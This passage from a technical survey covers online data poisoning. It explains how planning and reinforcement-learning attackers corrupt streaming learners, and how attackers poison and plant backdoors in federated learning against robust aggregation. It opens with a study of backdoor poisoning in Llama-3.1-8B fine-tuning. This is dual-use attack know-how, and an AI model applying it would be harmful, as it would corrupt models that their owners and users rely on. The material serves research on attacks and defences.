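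*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested an actual attack on the fine-tuning of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Poison at the start mostly failed, and further training on clean data reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Poison at the end worked well with at least about 100 poisoned samples. Both results resemble the 2018 findings for the final model under constant or slowly decaying steps. But spreading the poison evenly worked best, which the one-weight calculation does not predict. The paper leaves the explanation to future work.

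### Would averaging the models help?

Wang and Chaudhuri recommended learning methods in which no model depends heavily on a few examples. They suggested that the learner keep training as usual but make its predictions at time $t$ with the average of its recent models,

$$\bar\theta_t=\frac{2}{t}\sum_{s=t/2}^{t}\theta_s.$$

They conjectured that this would be less vulnerable, but did not test it. Averaging was already a standard technique for other reasons. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) describes the best-known version, Polyak–Ruppert averaging, which takes the mean of all the models so far to smooth out the noise in individual gradients.

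The one-weight example supports only half of the conjecture. With a constant step and $h=2$, averaging the second half of the models cuts the influence of the best block of 40 from 0.17 to 0.08. The last example now affects only one of the 200 averaged models, so the best block moves to the middle of the stream. With fast decay, however, averaging slightly increases the influence of the best block, from 0.14 to 0.17. That block lies at the start of the stream, so every averaged model has already been trained on it, and the models from the middle of the stream have had less time to recover than the final one. Averaging thus helps against a late burst but does not protect the schedule that Wang and Chaudhuri found most vulnerable.

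Later theory gives a guarantee for averaging with a constant step size. Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a learner that averages all its models and keeps each one within a distance $D$ of zero. Let $L$ be the expected loss on honest data, $\theta^*$ the best allowed model, $G$ a bound on the typical size of an honest gradient, and $\zeta_t$ the attacker's change to the gradient at step $t$, of size at most $B$. They proved that

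$$\mathbb{E}[L(\bar\theta)]-L(\theta^*)\le\frac{5D(G+B)}{2\sqrt T}+\frac{2D}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\zeta_t\|.$$

The attacker's contribution to the limit on the learner's loss depends on the total amount of corruption, not on where it falls, so choosing positions well can't push the loss above that limit. There is also a proof that no learning method can improve on this limit in general, except by a constant factor.

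The bound is of little use for streams as short as those in the 2018 experiments. Suppose the learner uses logistic regression with $D=1$ and inputs of length at most 1. Gradients then have length at most $G=1$, and two of them can differ by at most $B=2$. With 40 changed examples out of 400, the bound is 0.78, which is higher than the loss of 0.69 from guessing with all weights at zero. With 40 changed examples out of 40,000, the bound falls to about 0.04.

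A learner can also get a guarantee for its final model without averaging. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay*, Jiang, Bai and Li (2026) clip gradients to a maximum length and reduce the step size linearly over $T$ steps, to $1/T$ of its initial value. Their attacker can replace up to $K$ gradients at steps of its choice, after seeing the honest gradient each time. With high probability, the excess loss of the final model stays below a bound that grows with $K/T$.

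Setting the learner's step size requires an upper bound on $K$ in advance, and the constants in the proof are large. The guarantee is better than leaving the starting model untrained only if the attacker changes fewer than about one example in 2,000.

The experimental evidence on averaging is indirect. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) tested a form of averaging that gives recent models more weight, on image data with 40% wrong labels. The averaged model reached 65% accuracy while the learning rate was high, but fell to 55.5% as the rate decayed and the network memorised the wrong labels. The wrong labels were noise, so the experiment does not show how averaging would hold up against examples chosen to do harm.

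Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, tested a related idea against an attacker. They combined the predictions of two classifiers, one with a step size of 0.1 and the other with 0.0001. The fast classifier adapts to changes in honest data, and the slow one hardly reacts to a burst of poisoned data. The system adjusts each classifier's weight according to that classifier's performance on 200 clean validation examples.

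On MNIST, with 17% of the incoming data poisoned, the weight on the fast classifier fell from 0.92 to 0.08 during the attack, which did much less damage to the combination than to the fast classifier alone. But the attacker computed its poison against a single classifier and did not adapt it to the combination. The defence also relied on clean validation data and on a slow classifier that had finished learning before the attack began.

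## How can an attacker plan when it does not know the coming data?

The gradient attacks described so far work backwards from the end of the stream, so they need every example in advance. On a live stream, the attacker has to decide what to do with the current example before the next one arrives, and it can't change earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues showed that such an attacker can still plan by using past examples to predict future ones. In their tests on small problems, it often did almost as well as an attacker that knew the whole stream.

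### The attack as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a model of sequential choice. At each step, a decision-maker observes the current state, chooses an action and incurs a penalty. The next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. The state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

Zhang and colleagues describe online poisoning in these terms:

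- The state $s_t=(\theta_t,z_t)$ consists of the learner's model and the clean example that has just arrived.
- The action $a_t$ is the example that the attacker sends to the learner in place of $z_t$.
- The learner then updates its model to $\theta_{t+1}=f(\theta_t,a_t)$, where $f$ is its update rule, and the next clean example $z_{t+1}$ comes from a fixed distribution $P$.
- The cost of the step, $g(s_t,a_t)$, is the goal cost weighted by $\lambda$ plus the perturbation cost, as before.

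For a spam filter, the state would be the filter's weights and the incoming message, and the action would be the altered message. A policy $\phi$ is a rule that maps each state to an action. The attacker wants the policy with the lowest expected total cost,

$$V^{\phi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t g(s_t,\phi(s_t))\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

Zhang and colleagues used a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$ throughout, so a cost 100 steps away counts for 37% of its size and a cost 500 steps away for less than 1%. If every step has the maximum cost $C$, the discounted total is $C/(1-\gamma) = 100C$.

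The only random part of this process is the next clean example, which the attacker's action does not affect. Many problems in operations research have the same structure. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cloud operator who assigns virtual machines to servers. The operator knows how the servers work but not which requests will come next, and its choices have no direct effect on those requests. It can therefore use a record of past requests to calculate how any policy would have performed, without trying the policy on real servers. An attacker who knows the learner's update rule can simulate attacks on recorded examples in the same way.

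The assumption fails if the learner influences its own data. For example, a poisoned recommender system shows its users different items, and their clicks become its next training data. Zhang and colleagues' formulation does not cover that case.

### Planning, acting once and planning again

The attacker knows everything in this formulation except the distribution $P$, which it needs to calculate the expected cost. Zhang and colleagues' planning attacker estimates $P$ from the examples it has already observed and makes a new plan at every step:

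1. The attacker adds the latest clean example to its collection, which may include examples from before the attack. It treats every item in the collection as equally likely to appear next. This gives an estimated distribution $\hat P_t$.
2. It draws a random sequence of examples from the collection as a guess at what will follow $z_t$.
3. It simulates the learner on this guessed stream and searches for the $h$ poisoned examples that minimise the total cost,

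$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+h-1}}\;\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+h-1}\gamma^{\tau-t}\,g(s_\tau,a_\tau).$$

4. It sends the first of these examples to the learner and discards the rest of the plan.
5. It observes the learner's new model and the next clean example, then starts again.

The look-ahead horizon, $h$, is the number of steps in each plan. (In the previous section, $h$ stood for curvature.) Control engineers call this procedure model predictive control, and it is common in the car, aerospace and petrochemical industries.

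The third step is essentially the clairvoyant attack on an invented stream of $h$ examples, with a penalty on each change instead of a limit of $K$ changes. Zhang and colleagues solve it with IPOPT, a general-purpose program for nonlinear optimisation. If each example has 30 features and $h=80$, IPOPT optimises 2,400 numbers every time an example arrives. It may also return a plan that is only locally optimal, because the learner's updates make the problem non-convex.

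Replanning limits the effect of a bad guess about the coming data. Each new plan starts from the learner's actual model, so the attacker can correct for errors in the last guess. The attacker must therefore read the model at every step, as well as know the update rule.

*Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2019) uses the same procedure against a forecaster that predicts a series from its recent values. The attacker changes the series and leaves the forecaster's model alone. It assumes that future noise will equal its average of zero, instead of sampling it. That shortcut could mislead a poisoner when the data form separate groups. If half the examples lie near $-1$ and half near $+1$, their average is 0, which is typical of neither group. Random draws from past examples preserve the two groups.

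### Is one guessed future enough?

Zhang and colleagues considered averaging the cost over several guessed futures, but found in practice that one was sufficient. This is surprising, because planning for a single guess can go badly wrong. Sinclair and colleagues give an example in which a sailor has to choose a route before knowing the wind:

| Wind | Probability | Duration of route 1 | Duration of route 2 |
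|---|---|---|---|
| East | 49% | 100 | 1 |
| West | 51% | 50 | 51 |
| Average | | 74.5 | 26.5 |

Route 2 is much better on average. But a sailor who guesses one wind at random and plans for it will choose route 1 whenever the guess is west, which happens 51% of the time. The average trip then takes 51, nearly twice as long as always taking route 2.

Wrong guesses about the coming data matter less in poisoning, for two reasons. First, the learner trains only on what the attacker sends, never on the clean example, so the guessed examples affect the plan only through the penalty for changing them. Second, each example moves the model by a small step, so a plan covers many examples and errors in individual guesses tend to cancel out. The attacker also makes a new guess at each step, which averages out more of the error over time.

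Averaging over many guesses would solve the sailor's problem, but it doesn't always work. Sinclair and colleagues studied a planner that finds the best actions for each possible future separately, then chooses the opening action with the best average result. Such a planner overestimates how well its actions will turn out, because it makes each plan as if the decision-maker will know what comes next. They proved that its loss grows in proportion to the number of steps in some problems, but in others the loss is negligible. In a hiring problem with 100 candidates and 60 places, the planner came within 0.2% of the best policy using just one recorded sequence of candidates.

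### A test with two clusters

Zhang and colleagues first tested their attacker on a learner that sorts numbers into two clusters. The learner, online soft k-means, keeps an estimated centre for each cluster. It moves both centres towards each new example, and the nearer centre moves further.

The honest examples came in equal proportions from two bell curves with means $-1$ and $+1$ and a standard deviation of 1. The learner's centres started at $-2$ and $+2$, so honest data would pull them inwards. The attacker wanted them at $-3$ and $+3$ instead. It paid the squared size of each change, plus 10 times the sum of the centres' squared distances from their targets. The learner's step size was 0.01, the stream had 500 examples and the attacker planned 100 steps ahead. (The text gives this figure, but the legend of the plot in the 2020 version gives 80.)

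| Attacker | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Planning | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

Planning cut the cost by 65%, while the greedy attack, which considers only the immediate effect of each change, cut it by 7%. Knowing the true future would have reduced the planning attacker's cost by less than 1% more. These figures come from a single data stream. Margiotta and colleagues found greedy attacks highly efficient in their own setting, so this gap between planning and greedy attacks does not apply to every greedy attack.

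### Heavy changes first, light upkeep later

The planning attacker made large changes to the early examples, despite the high penalty for doing so, and quickly moved the centres towards their targets. It then made only the smaller changes needed to keep them there. The greedy attacker made small changes throughout and never moved the centres far.

A simplified model of the test reproduces this pattern. The two centres are mirror images, so it is enough to follow one of them. Let $x$ be its distance from the target, and suppose the attacker moves each example outwards by $u$. About half the examples belong to each cluster, so on average each example moves the centre by 0.5% of the gap between them. Honest examples lie on average 2 short of the target, which gives

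$$x_{t+1}=x_t+0.005\,(2-u_t-x_t),\qquad \text{cost}=20\,x_{t+1}^2+u_t^2.$$

The factor is 20 because there are two centres, each with a weight of 10. This model leaves out random variation in the data, but its totals are close to those in the experiment. Over 500 steps, it gives a cost of about 3,620 with no attack and 1,260 with the best policy.

| | First example | After the centres settle |
|---|---|---|
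| Best change to each example | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Distance of each centre from its target | 1 | 0.26 |
| Cost per step with the attack | 34 | 4.4 |
| Cost per step with no attack | 20 | 80 |

At first, the attacker's cost is higher than if it did nothing, but after about 17 examples it is lower. Early changes are worthwhile because honest examples take about 138 steps to undo half of any displacement, so moving the centre early reduces the goal cost for a long time. Once the centre is near its target, the attacker only has to counter the pull of the honest data.

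The attacker stops the centres slightly short of their targets, partly because discounting gives the later benefit of moving them the rest of the way less weight than the immediate effort. Without discounting, it would hold the centres about 0.1 from their targets instead of 0.26.

The first change in this model is almost four times the standard deviation of either cluster. Zhang and colleagues' attacker could make changes this large because they were penalised but not blocked by any input checks. A learner that rejected extreme values would force the attacker to move the centres more slowly.

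Control theorists have long known this pattern as the turnpike property. In many control problems, the best course of action moves quickly to an efficient steady state, stays near it for most of the time and may leave it towards the end. The time spent away from it stays below a fixed limit, however long the problem lasts. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, trace the name to a 1958 comparison with a driver on a long journey who detours slightly to use a fast road. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove the property for linear systems with quadratic costs and a local version of it for nonlinear systems. Most learners are nonlinear, so the theory makes the pattern likely but does not guarantee it for every attack.

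Near the end of a plan, the attacker has little reason to make changes, because most of their benefit would come after the plan ends. In Chen and Zhu's attack, the last planned action is exactly zero. An attacker who replans at every step never carries out these final actions, but if the look-ahead horizon is short, even the first action has little time to produce a benefit. In the simplified model, the best first change is 3.9 with no limit on the horizon, 3.6 with $h=80$ and only 1.7 with $h=20$.

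### Ten tasks on real data

Zhang and colleagues then ran ten tests on real datasets, five against online logistic regression and five against soft k-means. Most of the data came from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine learning datasets, and the rest was the 1s and 7s from MNIST. They compressed examples with more than 30 features to 30, and built each stream by drawing 300 examples at random from the dataset, with replacement. They also drew the learner's starting model and the attacker's target model at random. The attacker received 1,000 examples before the attack began.

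Against logistic regression, the attacker changed only the features. The attacker's goal cost depended on the angle between the learner's weights and the target weights, because the direction of the weights determines how the model classifies.

Computing time limited how far ahead the attacker could plan. Zhang and colleagues also tested a reinforcement-learning attacker, which needed 24 hours of training on a 12-core processor. They gave the planning attacker the same total time, just under five minutes per example, and chose the planning horizon $h$ to fit that limit.

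| Learner | Datasets, with number of features used | $h$ | Planning compared with clairvoyant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Banknote (4), Breast Cancer (9) | 80 | Matched it |
| Logistic regression | Cardiotocography (25), Sonar (30), MNIST (30) | 20 | Fell short |
| Soft k-means | User Knowledge (6), Seeds (8), Breast Cancer (10), Posture (11), MNIST (30) | 80 | Matched it |

The greedy attacker did only slightly better than no attack on all ten tasks. On most of the logistic regression tasks, the attackers that planned well did worse than the greedy attacker for roughly the first 50 steps and then gained a large advantage. On the three tasks with $h=20$, the planning attacker behaved like a mixture of the greedy attacker and those that planned well, and the reinforcement-learning attacker did better than the planner.

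Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short horizon. The simplified model supports this, since it predicts much smaller early changes with $h=20$. However, they did not run the same task with both horizons, and all three tasks with $h=20$ used logistic regression with at least 25 features. High dimension alone can't explain the weaker results, because the attacker matched the clairvoyant one on MNIST clustering with 30 features and $h=80$. A direct test would vary only $h$ on one of the three tasks.

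The tests also favoured an attacker that learns from past data. The distribution never changed, so old examples remained a good guide to new ones. Some datasets were also small: Sonar and Seeds each have just over 200 examples, so 1,000 random draws would normally include about 99% of them. The attacker had already seen nearly all the coming examples, though it did not know their order. A mail stream with new topics and senders would be harder to predict.

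The harm the attacks did is also difficult to judge, because Zhang and colleagues did not report how many more errors the learner made. They measured success by the attacker's total penalty, which combines a penalty for distance from the target model with one for changing the data.

Computing time matters less if the learner updates slowly. In the 2020 version, Zhang and colleagues recommend planning when the problem is of moderate size and the learner updates about once a day. For larger problems or faster updates, they recommend the reinforcement-learning attacker, which does not have to solve a new optimisation problem at every step.

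### How much does it cost not to know the distribution?

Zhang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on what the attacker loses by using an estimated distribution. Let $\varepsilon=\|\hat P-P\|_1$ be the sum of the differences between the estimated and true probabilities. Let $\hat\phi$ be the best policy for the estimated distribution and $\phi^*$ the best policy for the true one. If the cost of each step lies between 0 and $C$, then from any starting state,

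$$V^{\hat\phi}(s)-V^{\phi^*}(s)\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,C\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Both policies face the true distribution here, so the left-hand side is the extra cost that the attacker really pays.

The proof first takes a single policy and compares its expected cost under the two distributions. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference from any starting state. At the next step, the two distributions disagree about which example will arrive. Total costs lie between 0 and $C/(1-\gamma)$, so this disagreement can change the expected cost by at most $\varepsilon$ times half that range. Any remaining difference comes from later steps and is at most $\Delta$ again. Discounting both parts by one step gives

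$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,C}{2(1-\gamma)}+\gamma\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\le\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,C}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof then compares the costs of the two policies. Under the estimated distribution, $\hat\phi$ costs no more than $\phi^*$, because $\hat\phi$ is the best policy for that distribution. Under the true distribution, $\hat\phi$ can cost more only if the estimated distribution gives too low a cost for $\hat\phi$ or too high a cost for $\phi^*$. Each of these errors is at most $\Delta$, so the extra cost is at most $2\Delta$.

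The last part shows how $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the attacker collects data. Suppose there are $N$ possible examples and the attacker has $n$ independent samples. The total difference between the two distributions equals the largest value obtained by adding up the individual differences with a plus or minus sign on each. There are $2^N$ ways to choose the signs. For each one, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, makes a large error unlikely. Combining all of them gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

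$$\varepsilon\le 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2^{N+1}}{\delta}}.$$

The upper bound on the extra cost is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so the attacker needs four times as many samples to halve it.

This rate applies only if the number of possible examples is finite. For continuous data, Zhang and colleagues cite a slower rate, $n^{-s/(d+2s)}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $s$ is a constant that reflects how smooth the distribution is. With 30 features and $s=2$, the attacker would need about 131,000 times as many samples to halve the estimation error.

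### Testing the bound with numbers

Suppose there are 100 possible examples and the attacker has 1,000 samples. At 95% confidence, the formula gives $\varepsilon\le 0.38$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 9,900, so the bound on the extra cost is about $3{,}800\,C$. The total cost can never exceed $100\,C$, so the bound is uninformative here. The attacker would need about 1.4 million samples to bring it below $100\,C$.

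Much of this looseness comes from the way the proof adds up errors. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the standard argument lets the two processes drift apart by $\varepsilon$ at every step, without limit. Over many steps, the assumed error exceeds the total probability available. They track how much the two distributions still overlap and obtain the smallest possible general limit on the error for a single policy. In the notation used here, it is

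$$\Delta\le C\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}\right).$$

Doubling this, as before, gives an extra cost of at most $190\,C$ in the example, which is a twentieth of the original bound but still above the maximum of $100\,C$.

A much stronger limit follows from the structure of the poisoning problem, provided that the attacker may send any example it likes. Suppose the learner has a particular model and either of two clean examples might arrive. Whatever the attacker would send in the first case, it could also send in the second. The learner would then have the same model in both cases, and the future examples would have the same distribution. The only difference would be the price of changing one example, which is at most $C$. Under the best policy, the choice of next example can therefore change the total cost by at most $C$, whereas the original proof allows for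 a change of $C/(1-\gamma)$. With this smaller range, the same argument gives

$$V^{\hat\phi}(s)-V^{\phi^*}(s)\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,C\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

| Argument | Limit on extra cost with 1,000 samples | Samples needed for a limit below $100\,C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | $3{,}800\,C$ | 1.4 million |
| Lobel and Parr's formula, doubled | $190\,C$ | 360,000 |
| Using the structure of poisoning | $38\,C$ | 140 |

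Even the last figure is far larger than the gap in the clustering test, where the planning attacker's cost was less than 1% higher than that of an attacker that knew the coming data. All three limits allow for the worst possible data and costs, while conditions in the experiments were much milder.

None of the limits depends on how many parameters the learner has, as Zhang (2021) points out in *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking*. Planning against a more complex learner takes more computing, but the attacker does not need more data to estimate what will arrive. Wan, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for the wider class of problems in which chance enters only through outside inputs. If the decision-maker can observe those inputs, the amount of data it needs depends on their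 complexity and not on the number of states it controls. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, whereas a learner's weights can usually vary continuously.

The limits also assume a better attacker than the one in the experiments, one that finds the best possible policy for its estimated distribution. The planning attacker looks only $h$ steps ahead, considers one guessed future and relies on a solver that may miss the best plan. Zhang and colleagues' theorem thus gives the rate at which more data helps an ideal planner. The evidence that their practical attacker comes close to a clairvoyant one is experimental.

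## How does a reinforcement-learning attacker work without the learner's update rule?

The planning attacker needs a formula for the learner's update, and it must solve a new optimisation problem for every example that arrives. Zhang and colleagues also built an attacker that practises in advance on a simulated learner. It tries poisoned examples, records the attacker's loss for each one, and trains a neural network to choose examples that keep the long-run loss low. During the attack, the network turns each clean example into a poisoned one almost instantly.

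### An actor and a critic

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. An attacker can't estimate the value of every possible action and pick the best, as a program can in a board game, because a poisoned example with 30 numerical features can take infinitely many forms. Zhang and colleagues therefore used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for continuous actions that trains two networks together.

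The first network, the actor, is the policy $\phi$. It takes the state $s$, which consists of the learner's model and the incoming example, and outputs a poisoned example. The second network, the critic, takes $s$ and a proposed poisoned example $a$. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted cost of sending $a$ now and following the actor from then on.

Each practice step shows the attacker the cost of one poisoned example and the state $s'$ that follows. An accurate critic satisfies, on average,

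$$Q(s,a)=g(s,a)+\gamma\,Q(s',\phi(s')).$$

The critic's estimate before a step should equal the cost of that step plus the discounted estimate after it. Training adjusts the critic to shrink the difference between the two. The attacker can therefore learn about costs that lie hundreds of steps away without waiting for them.

The critic then trains the actor. The attacker computes how the estimated cost would change if the poisoned example changed slightly, and uses the chain rule to find how the actor's weights $w$ affect that example:

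$$\nabla_w J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\phi_w(s)}\;\nabla_w\phi_w(s)\big].$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost, and the attacker moves $w$ a small step against the gradient. Gradient attacks on a known stream also use the chain rule, but they differentiate through each of the learner's later updates. The critic replaces that calculation with an estimate learned from practice, so the learner's updates don't have to be differentiable.

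In the simplified clustering model from the previous section, suppose a centre is 1 away from its target and the actor currently moves each example outwards by 1. Moving it slightly further raises the perturbation cost at a rate of 2 per unit, but lowers all the other costs, now and later, at a rate of about 7.8 per unit. Once the critic has learned the costs of the best policy, its slope is $-5.8$, so the actor learns to make larger changes. The slope reaches zero at a change of 3.9, the best first change in that model. If the critic counted only the current step, the slope would reach zero at 0.1.

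In DDPG, the actor is trained to choose examples with a low estimated cost, so it tends to choose those whose cost the critic underestimates. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) reduces this problem by training two critics and using the higher of their two cost estimates. It also updates the actor less often than the critics, which gives the critics time to improve. Finally, it adds a little noise to the actions used in the critics' training, so that the actor can't exploit an error confined to a small range of actions. Most later work on learned poisoning policies uses TD3.

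### What the attacker still needs

The method is "model-free" because neither network's training uses a formula for the learner's update. The attacker only has to observe the model that results from each poisoned example. For example, an attacker who bought a copy of a spam filter could practise on it without knowing how its code adjusts the weights.

But the attacker still needs a copy of the learner to practise on. Zhang and colleagues trained their policy in a simulation that ran the learner's true update rule on data from before the attack, so the simulation needed the rule even though the training algorithm did not. An attacker with no copy would have to practise on the real learner, which it can't reset after a failed attempt. It would also run out of time. The attacks in Zhang and colleagues' tests lasted 300 or 500 steps, whereas a single practice episode in Margiotta and colleagues'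 experiments lasted 40,000.

Like the planner, the attacker has to read the learner's weights at every step. It also needs earlier examples to make the practice stream resemble the real one.

### One policy for the whole stream

On the two-cluster test, the learned policy finished with a total cost of 1,267, which was 2 more than the planner's. The test used a single stream, so that gap is too small to rank them. The policy also learned to make heavy changes early, as the planner did.

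For the ten tasks on real data, Zhang and colleagues trained each policy only once, on the 1,000 earlier examples. On most tasks, the policy came close to the planner and the clairvoyant attacker. It beat the planner on the three tasks where the planner's horizon was 20 steps, partly because the critic has no such cut-off. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, a 20-step horizon leaves out 82% of the total weight in the attacker's cost, and an 80-step horizon still leaves out 45%.

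The attacker had to run the planner's computation during the attack, but could train the policy beforehand. To poison a second stream of the same kind, the attacker could reuse the policy without further training, but would have to run the planner for another 24 hours. However, the policy's input does not include the target model, so an attacker with a new target would have to train a new policy.

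### Too many weights to observe

Margiotta and colleagues used TD3 to train an attacker that changes labels. They found that the attacker needed careful tuning, longer data streams and far more computation than a greedy attack, because the attacker has to learn by trial and error how the learner changes.

The learner's size was another obstacle. The linear learner had 10 weights and took inputs with 10 features, so the policy received 20 numbers. The two-layer network had 100 hidden units and 1,100 weights, which was already too many, so the policy received only the 100 weights in the last layer.

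That shortcut probably worked better in the test than it would elsewhere. The attacker's target had the same first layer as the honest model, and its last layer had the same weights with opposite signs, so the policy could observe exactly the weights that the attacker wanted to change. If the first layer had also differed, the policy could not have observed all of the learner's progress towards the target.

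Margiotta and colleagues used the best policy that appeared during training for their comparison, but the learned policies still had higher running costs than greedy attacks.

### Attacking a model that many clients train

Later work has mostly used reinforcement learning to attack federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients, which compute gradients on their own data and send them back. The server then combines the gradients into one update. Clients reuse their data, so this is not strictly online learning. A malicious client also has more freedom than a data poisoner, because it can send any gradient, including one that no training example could produce. But the attacker still has to act repeatedly on a changing model without knowing what the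 honest clients will send.

*Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (Li, Sun and Zheng, 2022) studies an attacker who controls 20 of 100 clients and wants to make the shared model as inaccurate as possible. The server picks ten clients at random in each of 1,000 rounds, so the attacker can act in about 90% of them. The attacker knows the server's step size and its rule for combining gradients, so reinforcement learning does not make up for an unknown update rule in this case. The attacker does not have the honest clients' data.

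The attack has three phases:

1. **Estimating the data.** For the first 100 rounds, the malicious clients behave normally. The attacker compares successive versions of the shared model to work out the average gradient. It then searches for images that would produce a similar gradient, and removes noise from them with a network trained on its own data.
2. **Practising.** The attacker simulates the server and the honest clients, using its own data and the reconstructed images, and trains a policy with TD3. This starts in the first round and continues until round 400.
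3. **Acting.** From round 100, the malicious clients use the latest version of the policy.

Li and colleagues call their method model-based and contrast it with earlier model-free attacks. The difference is smaller than the names suggest, since Li's and Zhang's groups both train a policy in simulation. But Zhang's attacker starts with a sample of clean data, while Li's has to reconstruct much of the data as training proceeds.

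The attacker has time to practise in simulation because real rounds are slow. Li and colleagues assumed that each real round takes 72 seconds while the server waits for its clients. A simulated round takes about 0.05 seconds, and by round 400 the attacker had trained its policy on 40 to 80 complete simulated training runs.

The policy can also be kept small. Its only inputs are the weights of the shared model's last hidden layer and the number of malicious clients that the server has selected. It outputs only two or three numbers, such as how many steps of gradient ascent to take on the model's loss and how much to scale up the result. Gradient ascent then computes the malicious gradient, which may have millions of entries.

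### Results against robust aggregation

Servers can use robust rules that limit the influence of unusual gradients. Li and colleagues tested four such rules, mainly on MNIST digits and EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters with 47 classes.

| Rule | How the server combines gradients | Accuracy under the learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | Uses the gradient that lies closest to its nearest neighbours | About 10% on MNIST, no better than guessing |
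| Geometric median | Finds the point with the smallest total distance to all gradients | Very low on MNIST |
| Clipped median | Shortens long gradients, then takes the median of each entry | About 50% on average on MNIST |
| FLTrust | Favours gradients that agree with one from a small trusted dataset | About 50% on EMNIST if the attacker has the trusted data |

The attack had little effect on FLTrust when the trusted data was representative and the attacker had no access to it. When the trusted data contained too many examples of one class, the attack did significant but unstable damage even without that access.

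The learned attack generally did more damage than three earlier attacks, although two of those had access to the honest clients' gradients. In one run with the clipped median, the server happened to select five malicious clients around round 200, and accuracy fell sharply under every attack. Accuracy soon recovered under the earlier attacks, which were based only on the current round, but stayed low under the learned policy.

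The attack worked well with 8 malicious clients out of 100 but did no significant damage with 7. This threshold may be less sharp than it looks, because Li and colleagues used the same random selection of clients when they compared attacks.

Reconstructing the honest data helped the attacker but was not essential. In one test, the learner's accuracy stayed below 10% with reconstruction and reached at most 20% when the attacker practised only on its own 200 images. Training was also unstable. More practice usually, but not always, improved the policy, and the attacker used the latest policy without checking whether an earlier one was better. Results varied widely between runs in two of three settings.

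Limiting the policy to two output numbers can weaken the attack. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network with 28 parameters on artificial data and let the policy choose all 28 entries of the malicious gradient. Accuracy fell to 68.9%, the lowest possible on that task, under both the clipped median and FLTrust. With a policy that chose only two numbers, accuracy stayed at 88% and 100%, respectively. Large models may therefore be harder to attack partly because it is difficult to train a policy with so many outputs.

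They also proved a limit on how much the attacker loses by practising on inaccurate data. Let $\delta$ bound the distance between the estimated distribution and that of any honest client, $\rho$ be the share of honest clients and $T$ the number of rounds. Compared with the best attack for the true data, the damage to the final model is smaller by at most

$$2T\rho\,\delta\,(c_1\eta+c_2),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on how sharply the loss responds to changes in the model and the data. Li and colleagues conclude that this limit grows only with $\sqrt T$ if the step size shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. That is true of the first term, but the second still grows with $T$.

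The extra growth looks avoidable, because the proof counts errors in measuring the loss in every round. The attacker's rewards add up to the final loss minus the initial loss, so only the errors at the start and the end matter. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss and a server that averages the gradients from all clients, so it does not cover the neural networks or the robust rules in the experiments.

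### Later attacks on federated learning

*Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023) applies the same approach to backdoors, which make the model misclassify inputs that contain a hidden trigger. The attacker trains a policy in simulation to adjust a few settings of a backdoor attack. *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Poisoning Attack Framework Against Federated Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one.

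*POLAR* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that both of these attacks need too much computing for federated learning. Its lighter method chooses which layers of the model to poison, since changing fewer layers makes the attack harder to detect. A network with $N$ layers has $2^N$ possible selections, too many to test. The attacker keeps a probability for each layer and uses these to draw a batch of random selections. It measures how well the backdoor works with each selection, then raises the probabilities of the layers in the successful ones. A penalty discourages it from choosing many layers.

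The method has no critic, and its reward depends only on how well the backdoor works in the current round. The attacker carries the probabilities over to the next round but does not estimate future rewards, so the method is closer to repeated search than to long-term planning. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture and how the server runs training, but not which defence the server uses.

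Yu and colleagues report improvements of up to 40% over earlier attacks across six defences. Against FLARE, a defence that filters out anomalous updates, the backdoor in a ResNet-18 image classifier worked on 74% of triggered inputs on average. An earlier attack that chose layers by fixed rules averaged 60%, and one that poisoned the whole model averaged 6%. With no defence, all three reached about 90%, so choosing layers well helped only when the attack faced a filter.

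Defenders also use reinforcement learning. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) trains a defence against simulated attackers and then adapts it to the real attacker. *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates each client's data distribution and trains a policy that sets the weight of each client's update.

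### Planning or practising?

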